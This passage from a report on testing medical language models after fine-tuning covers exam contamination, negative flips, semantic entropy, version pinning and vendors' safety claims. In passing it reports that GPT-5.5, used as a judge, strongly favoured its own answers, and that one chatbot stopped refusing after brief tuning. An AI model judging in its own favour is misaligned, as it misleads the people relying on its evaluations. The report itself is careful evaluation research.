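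Averages can also hide a weakness in one kind of question. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that models came close to expert accuracy overall on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly. But on questions that described a patient's history and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician.

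Benchmarks may also miss the loss because of contamination: many exam questions have been online for years, and a model may have seen them, with their answers, during training. A tuned model might still reproduce a memorised answer after it has lost the ability to apply the same fact to a patient. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* cites studies in which up to about 91.8% of test material had leaked, and in which scores fell after researchers rewrote the questions.

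Contamination does not always inflate scores noticeably. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, accuracy on published questions and on newly written ones was equivalent to within 5 percentage points. But the test had only 100 questions, and the new ones covered the same standard facts in different words.

Some exam questions are poor tests of knowledge. Ren and colleagues found MedQA questions that refer to images missing from the dataset. One asks what symptoms would result from damage to the part of the spinal cord marked by an arrow. A model that answers correctly may have guessed, used clues in the text or memorised the answer, so a change in its score on such questions is weak evidence that its medical knowledge has changed.

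### Clues in the answer options

Multiple-choice questions give the model the right answer alongside three wrong ones, which a clinician asking an open question does not do. Calderon and colleagues found that models can recognise some answers they cannot produce unaided. According to the study of Spanish exams, models can sometimes beat random guessing from the options alone, with the question removed.

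Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested how much correct answers depend on the format. They ran eight models on four sets of medical questions, chose 100 questions that the models had answered correctly, and changed them in several ways:

- They shuffled the options, and in a harder version added wrong ones to make 26.
- They proposed an answer and asked whether it was true or false, with or without the other options.
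- They replaced the correct option with "None of the above", or left that option out and told the model to give that reply if nothing listed was right.

Shuffling the options had little effect on most of the large models, but the small ones often changed their answers. All eight models had trouble when the correct option was missing. With only an instruction to state when no option was correct, most responded correctly less than 40% of the time. A clinician who asks which of four drugs is safest for a patient needs to know if none of them is safe, but a standard exam never tests whether a model can identify such cases.

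Wen and colleagues attribute the small models' failures when answer options were shuffled to memorised answers. These models did better on true-or-false versions of the questions, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not always apply it. Warner and colleagues found that the order of options affects small models' answers in general, so memorisation may not be the only cause.

Chance may explain some of the inconsistency too. Wen and colleagues started with questions the models had answered correctly and sampled the new answers with some randomness, so even unchanged questions would produce a few failures. The original scores may also contain an error, since o1-mini and a much larger Llama model have identical results on three of the four exams. These problems make the exact figures less certain but are unlikely to explain failures as frequent as those in the "None of the above"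 tests.

Wen and colleagues expect that people would handle most of these changes well, but they did not test any people. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues collected answers from human experts and four models on 800 patient cases, many of them reworded. They report that people and models respond differently to such changes.

### Exam gains that do not carry over to patient records

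Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench to test decisions about real hospital patients. It uses 1,000 admissions drawn equally from four time periods in an American intensive care database. In one task, the model receives the patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the medication list, and chooses the missing drugs from eight options. Many of the wrong options interact dangerously with the right ones. In the other task, the model chooses the procedures the patient had.

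The table shows accuracy in per cent for four medical models, with the general model's score first.

| Medical model | General model | MedQA | MR-Bench drugs | MR-Bench procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | 46.2 → 59.7 | 23.7 → 21.4 | 50.4 → 32.4 |
| m1-7B-23K | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2 → 71.9 | 21.3 → 20.6 | 59.5 → 57.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2 → 66.4 | 21.3 → 22.0 | 59.5 → 59.9 |
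| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 72.3 | 15.3 → 22.5 | 41.6 → 52.1 |

MedGemma-4B gained 13.5 points on MedQA but lost 18 on choosing procedures, which is too large a loss to be chance. The m1 model gained 13.7 points on MedQA and lost 0.7 and 2 points on the two MR-Bench tasks, but with about 1,000 cases, losses that small could easily be noise.

These two models were exceptions. Of the 13 medical models that Ren and colleagues tested, 10 improved on MR-Bench. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the base model. The two HuatuoGPT models had similar medical tuning, and the one built on Llama improved far more, but it still scored below the one built on Qwen, which was already better at these tasks.

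Ren and colleagues call the general models "base models", but all of them had already been instruction-tuned. MedGemma may also have been built from the same earlier model as the general Gemma 3 assistant, rather than from the assistant itself, because MedGemma had medical pretraining before its chat tuning.

MR-Bench is an imperfect measure of lost knowledge. It treats what the hospital did as the right answer, although another drug might have been equally suitable. A question can also have several correct options, so a model used to single-answer exams might choose only one and lose marks without having forgotten anything. MedGemma's decline is good evidence that an exam gain can hide a decline elsewhere, but not that MedGemma lost medical facts.

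Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, found a similar split in results on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B on 2,000 examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000. The reinforcement learning raised its score by 23% on a test set from Stanford and lowered it by 19% on one from the National Institutes of Health. Reading images is a different skill from recalling drug facts, but a developer who published only the Stanford result would have reported a clear success.

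### What conversation tests add and miss

HealthBench avoids some of the problems with exams because it has no answer options. A judge model grades each response against a list of criteria written by medical experts. A response can gain points for a warning or a useful follow-up question and lose points for unsafe or unsuitable advice.

Ren and colleagues reproduce the rubric for a question about taking massive doses of vitamins to regrow hair. Its positive criteria add up to 75 points. A response can earn 26 of them by clarifying the question or seeking more context, and 5 by having no factual errors. Several other criteria reward specific correct statements, such as that people can overdose on vitamins, so a model loses more if it gets those wrong. But it might lose only the 5 points for a mistake the experts did not anticipate, such as a wrong upper limit for vitamin A, and only if the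 judge notices it. A tuned model that has learned to ask more questions could therefore score higher overall while making more factual errors.

Scores also depend heavily on the judge. Ren and colleagues used two judges to score the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responses to 500 HealthBench prompts. GPT-4.1, the official judge, gave 0.247 and GPT-4.1 mini gave 0.420. Some of the gap came from ambiguous wording. One criterion was whether the response "clarifies" which vitamins the user means. GPT-4.1 mini accepted a response that named some vitamins, whereas GPT-4.1 required it to ask the user. In another case, GPT-4.1 mini correctly noted that the response had not asked for clarification but did not apply the penalty for this.

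Using one judge for both the parent model and its derivative removes only part of this problem, because tuning changes a model's style, and a lenient judge may give more credit to one style than another.

### What expert readers catch

Experts can find errors that these tests miss. Clinicians, for example, found faults in Flan-PaLM's long answers that its exam results had not revealed. Ren and colleagues describe expert review as the gold standard, and cite randomised, double-blind studies in which specialists and simulated patients assessed a diagnostic chatbot. Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring an answer because they know who or what wrote it. A rubric can direct their attention to a contraindication they might otherwise overlook.

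Automated judges can be useful if they have a specific fact to check. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to score answers to questions with known solutions, and validated its scores against human annotations. Checking an answer against a known solution is easier than deciding which of two unfamiliar medical answers is better.

Expert review is expensive, so clinicians usually read only a small sample. If a derivative gives a new wrong answer to a share q of questions, the chance that a random sample of n responses contains at least one such error is:

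1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A sample of 100 responses has a 99.4% chance of including at least one affected question if tuning has affected 5% of questions, but only a 9.5% chance if it has affected 1 in 1,000. Even when the sample includes one, the reviewer has to recognise the error. A blinded review of 100 ordinary responses can therefore expose a model that often gives bad advice, but it would probably not include the question about simvastatin and clarithromycin.

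## Which tests would detect the loss before and after deployment?

A developer can ask a model the same questions before and after tuning, then have clinicians read every answer that went from right to wrong. Reading these answers instead of a random sample makes the clinicians more likely to find a rare but dangerous loss. The method works only for facts that the questions cover, and only if someone has kept the earlier model or a record of its answers.

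### Negative flips

Software engineers run regression tests after an update to check that everything that used to work still does. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to image classifiers by measuring negative flips, which are items that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all items that are negative flips, so it is the same measure as forgetting.

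Two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting points, both scored 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, a change called a negative flip, on roughly 5% of the images. The second copy was trained on no new data, so a negative flip is not proof that new training overwrote a fact.

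In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in language models. They tuned Llama 1 and its successor, Llama 2, for the same tasks in the same way. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but on 10.27% of the questions Llama 2 was wrong where Llama 1 had been right. These negative flips were most common when the two versions had similar scores, so comparing answers question by question is worth doing even when average accuracy is stable.

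If a new model gets too many questions wrong that the old one got right, its developer can try to repair it. Yan and colleagues penalised a new model for departing from the old one's outputs, particularly where the old one was right. This cut negative flips, the answers that changed from right to wrong, from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate. A related method cut the rate of lost answers on HellaSwag to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. Neither team tested its method on medical questions.

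### A validation procedure

A hospital or developer could test a new version in six steps:

1. Choose a reference model, either the parent or the last version the hospital approved. Save its answers, its prompt and settings, and any documents it retrieves.
2. Ask both models the same questions several times, with the same prompt and scoring.
3. List every question that the reference model gets right and the new version gets wrong.
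4. Ask those questions again to see whether the difference persists.
5. Have two clinicians independently grade the harm that each wrong answer could do.
6. Compare the results with limits set before the test.

The clinicians should not know which model wrote an answer, so the set should mix wrong answers from the new version and the reference model, with all labels removed. Including the reference model's mistakes also lets the clinicians judge the severity of those that the new version corrected.

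An answer can cause harm by what it leaves out. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health topics, counts a response as harmful if it contains unsafe advice or an unsafe omission. Clinicians grading the answers may disagree. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (2026), agreement between clinicians was 0.92 in one experiment and 0.57 to 0.61 in another, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A third clinician should therefore settle disagreements, especially about whether an error is severe.

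The limits in this table are invented, but they show how a hospital could take severity into account.

| Possible harm | Example of a lost answer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Approves clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin | No confirmed losses |
| Moderate | Recommends too low a dose of a painkiller | 0.5% of the reference model's correct answers |
| Minor | Gives the wrong year for a guideline | 3% of the reference model's correct answers |
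| Any | – | Overall accuracy falls by no more than 1 point |

Gains elsewhere should not offset a severe loss. Developers can also build a limit on losses into training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that required the negative flip rate to be zero or to stay below a fixed value. Such a limit is not enough alone, because a developer could meet it by releasing the old model unchanged.

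### What to ask

The questions should focus on facts that could hurt someone if the model got them wrong, such as doses, interactions and contraindications. Results on other safety questions are a poor substitute. In *WHBench*, models' pass rates ranged from 88.7% to 100% for recognising urgent cases, but from 18.4% to 94.3% for awareness of contraindications. Doses need their own questions because models may handle numbers worse than words. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* found this in two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and people did better than both on numerical questions.

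A hospital should add questions about its own guidelines, such as which antibiotic it uses first for a given infection. The model will probably need retrieval to answer these, so the test should include the whole system. Also running the general medical questions without retrieval would reveal losses that retrieval hides until a search fails.

Each important fact should appear in several forms. For simvastatin, the set could include:

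- an open question about whether a patient on simvastatin may take clarithromycin
- a multiple-choice question about which antibiotic to avoid
- a version in which none of the listed antibiotics is safe
- a case in which a doctor asks how to treat a chest infection and the patient's medication list happens to include simvastatin.

The last form tests whether the model warns a doctor who has not thought to ask about the interaction.

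A medical derivative might also pass a test with one wording and fail it with another. In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) collected instructions written by doctors and tried them on seven models. Performance varied substantially with the phrasing, especially for models trained on clinical data. Domingo-Aldama and colleagues reworded both the questions and the answer options, and ran each dataset three times with each of three prompts.

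Typing errors are probably a lower priority. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (2026) tested three models on text with typing errors, sound-alike words or missing words. In 56% of the 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. Missing words reduced performance the most, so it makes sense to include some questions that leave out a detail.

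### Controls

Some answers will change by chance, so a single run can mislead, and the reference model has to be run against itself, as described earlier. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of Llama and Qwen 2,000 exam questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but the newer model did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions. Testing each Llama model once, with randomness turned off, missed 42% of the questions that repeated sampling classed as changed. Of the changes it did find, 25% did not count as reliable.

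However, Cacioli's criterion was lenient because it counted a difference of two correct answers out of ten as reliable. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, even if the model has not changed. The true number of changes is therefore probably lower, although about 71% of the changes counted as reliable in Llama were differences of at least four answers out of ten.

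Cacioli estimates that three samples per question are enough for a reliable comparison across the whole test. Three are too few to judge a single question, since a model that answers it correctly 80% of the time will get all three right only about half the time. A tester could use three samples to find possible losses, then take ten new samples per flagged question from each model. Only the new samples should count in the final comparison, because some questions will have been flagged because the reference model happened to answer them correctly in the first round.

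The scoring program also needs checking. Clinicians will notice any right answer it has marked wrong when they read the apparent losses. The check should include answers marked correct, because clinicians would not otherwise see a scoring error that hides a loss. It should also be larger than Agha and Anwar's check of 50 answers, because a perfect match on 300 would lower the highest plausible error rate from 7% to about 1%.

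Testing many specialties separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. One of Agha and Anwar's derivatives seemed to retain an unusual share of its parent's answers about the skeletal system (p = 0.004), but after correction for 85 tests, p was 0.31. The correction applies to claims about patterns, such as a decline in one specialty, and is not a reason to dismiss a confirmed error about a fatal drug interaction.

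### How many questions are enough?

The formula given earlier for finding an error in a sample of responses also applies to test questions. If tuning has removed 1% of the facts that the reference model gets right, a test of 300 facts drawn from all those it gets right has a 95% chance of including at least one of the lost facts.

If a test of n facts finds no losses, the same formula gives an upper limit on the loss rate of about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. The table gives this limit for different numbers of confirmed losses.

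| Questions the reference model got right | No losses | 1 loss | 3 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

Only questions that the reference model answers correctly count towards n. If it gets 80% right, the tester needs 3,750 questions to have 3,000 that could reveal a loss.

Testers also have to calculate the limit separately for each level of severity. If only 150 of the 3,000 questions concern potentially fatal mistakes and the new version loses none of them, it could still have lost up to 2% of such facts, even though the limit for the whole set is 0.1%. Including more questions about dangerous facts solves this, but the overall average then no longer represents the questions clinicians usually ask.

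These calculations assume that the questions are independent and representative, and both assumptions can easily fail. For example, if 3,000 questions test only 600 facts in five wordings each, and the model gets all five right or all five wrong, the upper limit after a clean test is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Facts about similar drugs may also be lost together, as the experiments on similar names suggest. And a set of common textbook facts, however large, reveals little about rare interactions.

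A hospital can avoid the sampling problem by testing every fact on a short list of those most dangerous for the model to lose. It still has to ask each question more than once, because the model's answer may vary.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

To compare long answers, which can be mostly right but wrong on one point, Echterhoff and colleagues score each response against a reference text and subtract the old model's score from the new model's. When they updated Llama 1 to Llama 2 on a conversation-summarising task, the average score barely changed, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Their measure, ROUGE-1, counts words shared with the reference text, so a trivial change in wording could lower the score. Replacing "may take" with "may not take" would also barely change it.

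Claim-by-claim checking is better suited to medicine. A program or reviewer splits the response into separate factual claims, checks each one against a trusted source, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not covered. A clinician then reviews the claims that were contradicted or not covered.

The wrong answer about simvastatin from the start of this report contains at least three claims: that the patient may take clarithromycin, that the daily limit is 20 mg, and that the patient should report muscle pain. The source contradicts the first claim, and the third is sound advice. The 20 mg limit is correct when simvastatin is taken with amlodipine but not with clarithromycin, so a checker given only "the limit for simvastatin is 20 mg" might accept it. Each claim therefore has to name the drugs and the patient it applies to.

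This method cannot find a missing warning, because there is no claim to check. The tester also needs a list of facts that a safe response must include. The share of supported claims can also mislead, because a response with one dangerous error scores 80% if it makes five claims and 95% if it makes 20. When tuning has changed the length of responses, the number of harmful errors per response is a fairer comparison.

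### Semantic entropy and calibration

Testers can find some errors without an answer key. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right form of a protein in some answers and a different form in others.

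The method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that differences in wording do not count. In the version that needs only the model's answers, p_c is the share of answers in group c, and the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If seven say that a patient on simvastatin must not take clarithromycin and three say that the combination is acceptable, H is about 0.61. If all ten answers have different meanings, H is 2.3.

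For a long response, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and have a model write questions that would be answered by each claim. They then sample three new answers to each question and measure how well these agree with the original claim. This can show which parts of a paragraph are doubtful.

Researchers usually judge such methods by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, report a similar result on obstetrics exam questions, with 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.62 for perplexity, a measure based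 on word probabilities.

In radiology, the method improved accuracy but rejected more than half of the questions. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 51.7% of 706 questions about medical images. Removing the questions with high entropy raised accuracy to 76.3% on the remaining 334. The filter had removed about 110 questions that the model got right, and about 80 of the remaining answers were still wrong.

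Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that it had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for wrong answers that stayed the same in 15 further samples, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. Repeated errors did not become rarer in larger models, at least on the study's science and trivia questions. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), in some datasets nearly half of the answers that a model repeats consistently are wrong.

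Entropy can miss errors introduced by tuning, which is a serious limitation. If the training data teach a model that 20 mg of simvastatin is safe with clarithromycin, the model may say so every time, and its entropy will be zero. Comparing its answers with the parent model's could still reveal the error. Comparing them with those of a model from another developer could too, because different models often repeat different errors. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Models trained on the same synthetic data might share more of their errors.

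Repeated sampling also takes more computation, since ten answers can require comparing up to 45 pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average. In *Different Questions, Different Models* (2025), a study of clinical exam questions, simple measures taken from the reasoning in a single response performed nearly as well as semantic entropy.

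A calibration test shows whether the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. The tester records both models' confidence on the same questions, calculates the calibration error described earlier, and then looks separately at the questions that the original model answered correctly and the tuned model gets wrong. If the tuned model is still 95% confident in most of these wrong answers, its confidence scores won't help users notice the errors.

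Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a model's confidence can identify the answers that an update has broken. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the new model's low confidence identified these answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 when they used only questions that the old model got right. The AUROC fell to 0.59 to 0.63 when they included questions that the old model got wrong, probably because the new model was also unsure about many questions that neither version could answer. Low confidence can therefore suggest that an answer is wrong, but it is a poor guide to whether the update caused the error.

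### When the vendor controls the model

A hospital that buys access to a closed model usually cannot test the base model. It can still count the first version's errors against an answer key before approving it, then compare later versions with that one.

The hospital should request a specific dated version of the model (version pinning) and record that version with every answer. Pinning may not prevent every change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but a problem with the rerun could also explain it.

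*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper attributes this to a possible change in the vendor's systems, but random variation could also explain a single failure. This result doesn't prove that vendors change pinned models. A hospital can easily check for changes by rerunning a small set of questions every week.

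The hospital should rerun the full set whenever it knows something has changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new model versions, edited prompts and updated retrieval documents can all alter a product's behaviour without visibly changing its code. The hospital needs to save the reference model's answers beforehand, because the vendor may withdraw the old version. It should also compare each new version with the original reference model as well as the last approved version. Otherwise, ten updates could each lose a different 0.5% of the original correct answers and all pass, even though together they lose 5%.

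Before switching versions, the hospital can run a silent trial. The new version receives copies of real questions, but clinicians see only the approved version's answers. Software finds the pairs of answers that differ in meaning, and reviewers grade them without knowing which version produced which. The trial needs no answer key and uses clinicians' own wording. It will miss errors that both versions make.

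After the switch, clinicians should review a random sample of live answers, plus extra answers on high-risk subjects such as drug interactions and children's doses. Random sampling is a slow way to find rare errors. At 100 answers a week, clinicians would need 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one answer in 1,000.

Another option is to keep the old version as a backup, but it is hard to decide when to use it. Sheng and Lu sent the old model the 10% of questions that seemed most at risk. Of the three examples they describe, all from mathematics or programming, only one showed a clear net gain, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

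### Cost, leaked questions and outdated answers

The procedure takes time, but software does most of the repetitive work. Asking two models 3,750 questions three times each produces 22,500 responses, and a program can score the multiple-choice ones. Suppose the new version wrongly answers 270 of the 3,000 questions the reference model got right. If two clinicians each spend three minutes on every error, grading takes 27 hours of clinician time. Grading as many errors from the reference model doubles that, and open-ended answers need more expert time. Writing good questions may take longer than any of this. A small clinic could start with the 300 facts whose loss is most likely to cause serious harm, or share the work with other clinics.

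But sharing makes leaks more likely, and so does testing a model on the vendor's computers, because the vendor receives the questions. If the questions end up in the training data, memorised answers could hide a loss. The hospital can ask the vendor not to train on its questions, keep some unpublished questions for final approval only, and replace part of the set each year. If a model does much better on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, it may have seen the old ones. Developers should not use the final questions to choose between training methods, because this would gradually fit the model to the test.

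Reference answers also go out of date, so each one should have a source and a review date. When a guideline changes, a new model that gives the updated advice will seem to have lost a correct answer. Clinicians grading the losses should notice this, provided they can mark the reference answer itself as wrong. If both models give the old advice, however, the scoring program will mark both correct, and the clinicians will miss the error because they see only answers marked wrong. Someone therefore has to recheck the reference answers whenever a guideline changes, including those to questions both models seem to have answered correctly.

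## What safety claims can developers, hospitals and regulators make?

A safety claim about a medical model is based on a test of one version, and each round of tuning produces a new version. How much of the claim applies to the new version depends on what the test measured and whether anyone has repeated it since the tuning.

### "It passes medical exams"

Google made a claim of this kind for MedGemma in October 2026. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter text version answered 86.2% of MedQA questions correctly. When that version was released, the only open model with a higher score was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

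The 86.2% score supports a claim only about the MedGemma model that was tested, on that exam. A company that tunes MedGemma for its own product can't quote the score, because tuning produces a different model that may answer many questions differently. The company would have to run the exam again, which takes little compute.

Some of MedGemma's MedQA score also reflects practice on similar questions. Google trained MedGemma on a larger model's responses to MedQA's training questions and on about 200,000 synthetic questions modelled on them. But MedGemma also improved on MedXpertQA, which Google did not use in training, so practice on MedQA cannot explain the whole gain.

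### Do vendors compare a model with its parent?

Google has published a partial comparison. Sellergren and colleagues list MedGemma's scores beside those of Gemma 3, the general model of the same size. The table gives some of these scores as percentages, and its last two rows are subjects from MMLU.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.4 | 64.1 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
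| MedXpertQA (text) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 25.7 |
| Clinical knowledge | 70.2 | 71.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| College biology | 77.8 | 70.8 | 93.8 | 96.5 |

Sellergren and colleagues write that MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 on all the text-only medical tests, but their figures include a tie and a decline. On the 144-question college biology exam, the smaller MedGemma answered 10 fewer questions correctly than Gemma 3 did. The difference could be due to chance, but MedGemma still missed at least 10 questions that Gemma 3 got right.

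The other totals are even less informative about lost answers. The two larger models each missed 37 of the 265 clinical knowledge questions, and these could be the same 37 or entirely different ones. Google could settle this by publishing both models' answers.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Google lists the larger MedGemma's scores as obtained with test-time scaling (extra computation while answering) but gives no such label to Gemma 3's, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Google also built the smaller MedGemma from Gemma 3's pretrained version, so the Gemma 3 assistant is not exactly its parent.

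In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's total exam scores before and after RLHF. Outsiders cannot make even this comparison for the two best-known clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Their makers have not disclosed which base models they use or how they trained them, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

### "It was built on a validated model"

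Sellergren and colleagues offer MedGemma as a starting point for other developers. One advantage they list is that a developer can keep a frozen copy, which helps with documentation and reliability. If a hospital runs the model on its own computers, the vendor cannot replace it without the hospital knowing, but the model is no longer frozen once someone tunes it.

Google researchers fine-tuned two of the company's models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, on three new datasets, including a set of chest X-rays called SIIM-ACR. On the X-rays, the tuned Gemma 3 gave the most common answer every time, while the tuned MedGemma did not. Evidence that Gemma 3 could read images before tuning would not have shown that the tuned version could.

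A parent model's test results can still help a developer choose which model to tune. Sellergren and colleagues found that MedGemma's advantage over Gemma 3 was greatest when they tuned both on a tenth of the available data. That supports choosing MedGemma for a project with little training data, but it does not show that the finished product is safe. Google itself advises developers to validate safety and reliability for each application.

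### "It was tuned for safety"

Developers commonly test safety tuning by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. A doctor's question about prescribing clarithromycin with simvastatin is not a harmful request, so a model could refuse every request in such a test and still approve this dangerous combination.

Refusals and medical accuracy can also change independently. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm became less accurate but did not refuse less often. Zheng and colleagues' chatbot stopped refusing after it was trained on ten unrelated examples. A developer who tunes a model for any purpose therefore has to repeat both the accuracy tests and the refusal tests.

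Physicians' ratings of factual accuracy are more relevant evidence. Google had three physicians rate each answer to a set of open-ended questions, and they rated 18.5% of Gemma 3 4B's answers as inaccurate, compared with 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's. Sellergren and colleagues correctly describe this as a relative fall of about 17%, but the absolute difference is about 3 percentage points. The set appears to contain only 130 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. After further tuning, physicians would have to rate the new model's answers.

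### "Clinicians prefer its answers"

The best evidence for this kind of claim concerns OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The 620 questions came from physicians who had used OpenEvidence in June 2026, and the raters judged answers to questions in their own specialty.

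The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of checking. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also favoured it, but by a smaller margin.

The study measured physicians' preferences, which depend only partly on whether the facts are correct. All four systems did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality, although the physicians in the main analysis saw no citations and could judge only by sources mentioned in the text. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which is hardly long enough to check every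 dose in two answers.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, under a plan it had agreed on with outside researchers. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues have released the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the analysis.

After a system is updated, it is particularly hard to tell whether a preference result still applies. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system only as the version available on June 15, 2026, because it had no version number. A hospital that reads the study today cannot tell whether it is buying the system the study's physicians rated.

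### Two comparisons of commercial tools

Another 2026 study, reported by TechTarget, reached the opposite conclusion. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against three general models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench items.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
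| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, which is no real difference. Gemini answered 39 more. Twelve clinicians also reviewed answers to 100 real questions from physicians, without knowing which system had written them. The general models also did better in this review, and the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

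*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both vendors objected to the study. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, citing contaminated exam questions and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stood by the study and their disclosures. UpToDate's maker complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the results because the researchers had published only some of the 100 real questions.

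Contamination and the use of AI models to assess the answers are both fair concerns. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat their physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Neither problem applies to the clinicians' review of real questions, though Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, suggested that the general models' fluency gave them an advantage.

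The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence, while the earlier study took its real questions from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. Doctors may ask the two systems different things. The earlier study's clinicians also scored each answer separately, whereas Feng and colleagues' physicians chose between two answers. Two of the three general models had changed versions between the studies.

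Neither study can show that medical tuning made a model forget anything. The systems are not known to share a starting model, so an 8-point gap on MedQA could come from a weaker starting model, a different search system or a different prompt. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes a similar point about openly available models. Most of the medical models in that study did no better than several general ones, but the models also differed in age, scale and design, so the results are not evidence that medical fine-tuning fails.

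The NYU and Texas researchers' test was too small to establish their conclusion that the clinical tools "are likely safe for routine use". Even if reviewers had found no harmful answers among 100, up to 3% of answers to similar questions could still be harmful. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

### Does only the deployed system matter?

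A hospital might reasonably argue that it should ignore the base model and compare the finished system with its real alternatives, such as another product or a doctor with a reference book. Patients don't consult the base model. If tuning made the model lose 50 correct answers but also made it able to answer at all, patients are better off. Retrieval may also supply the missing facts.

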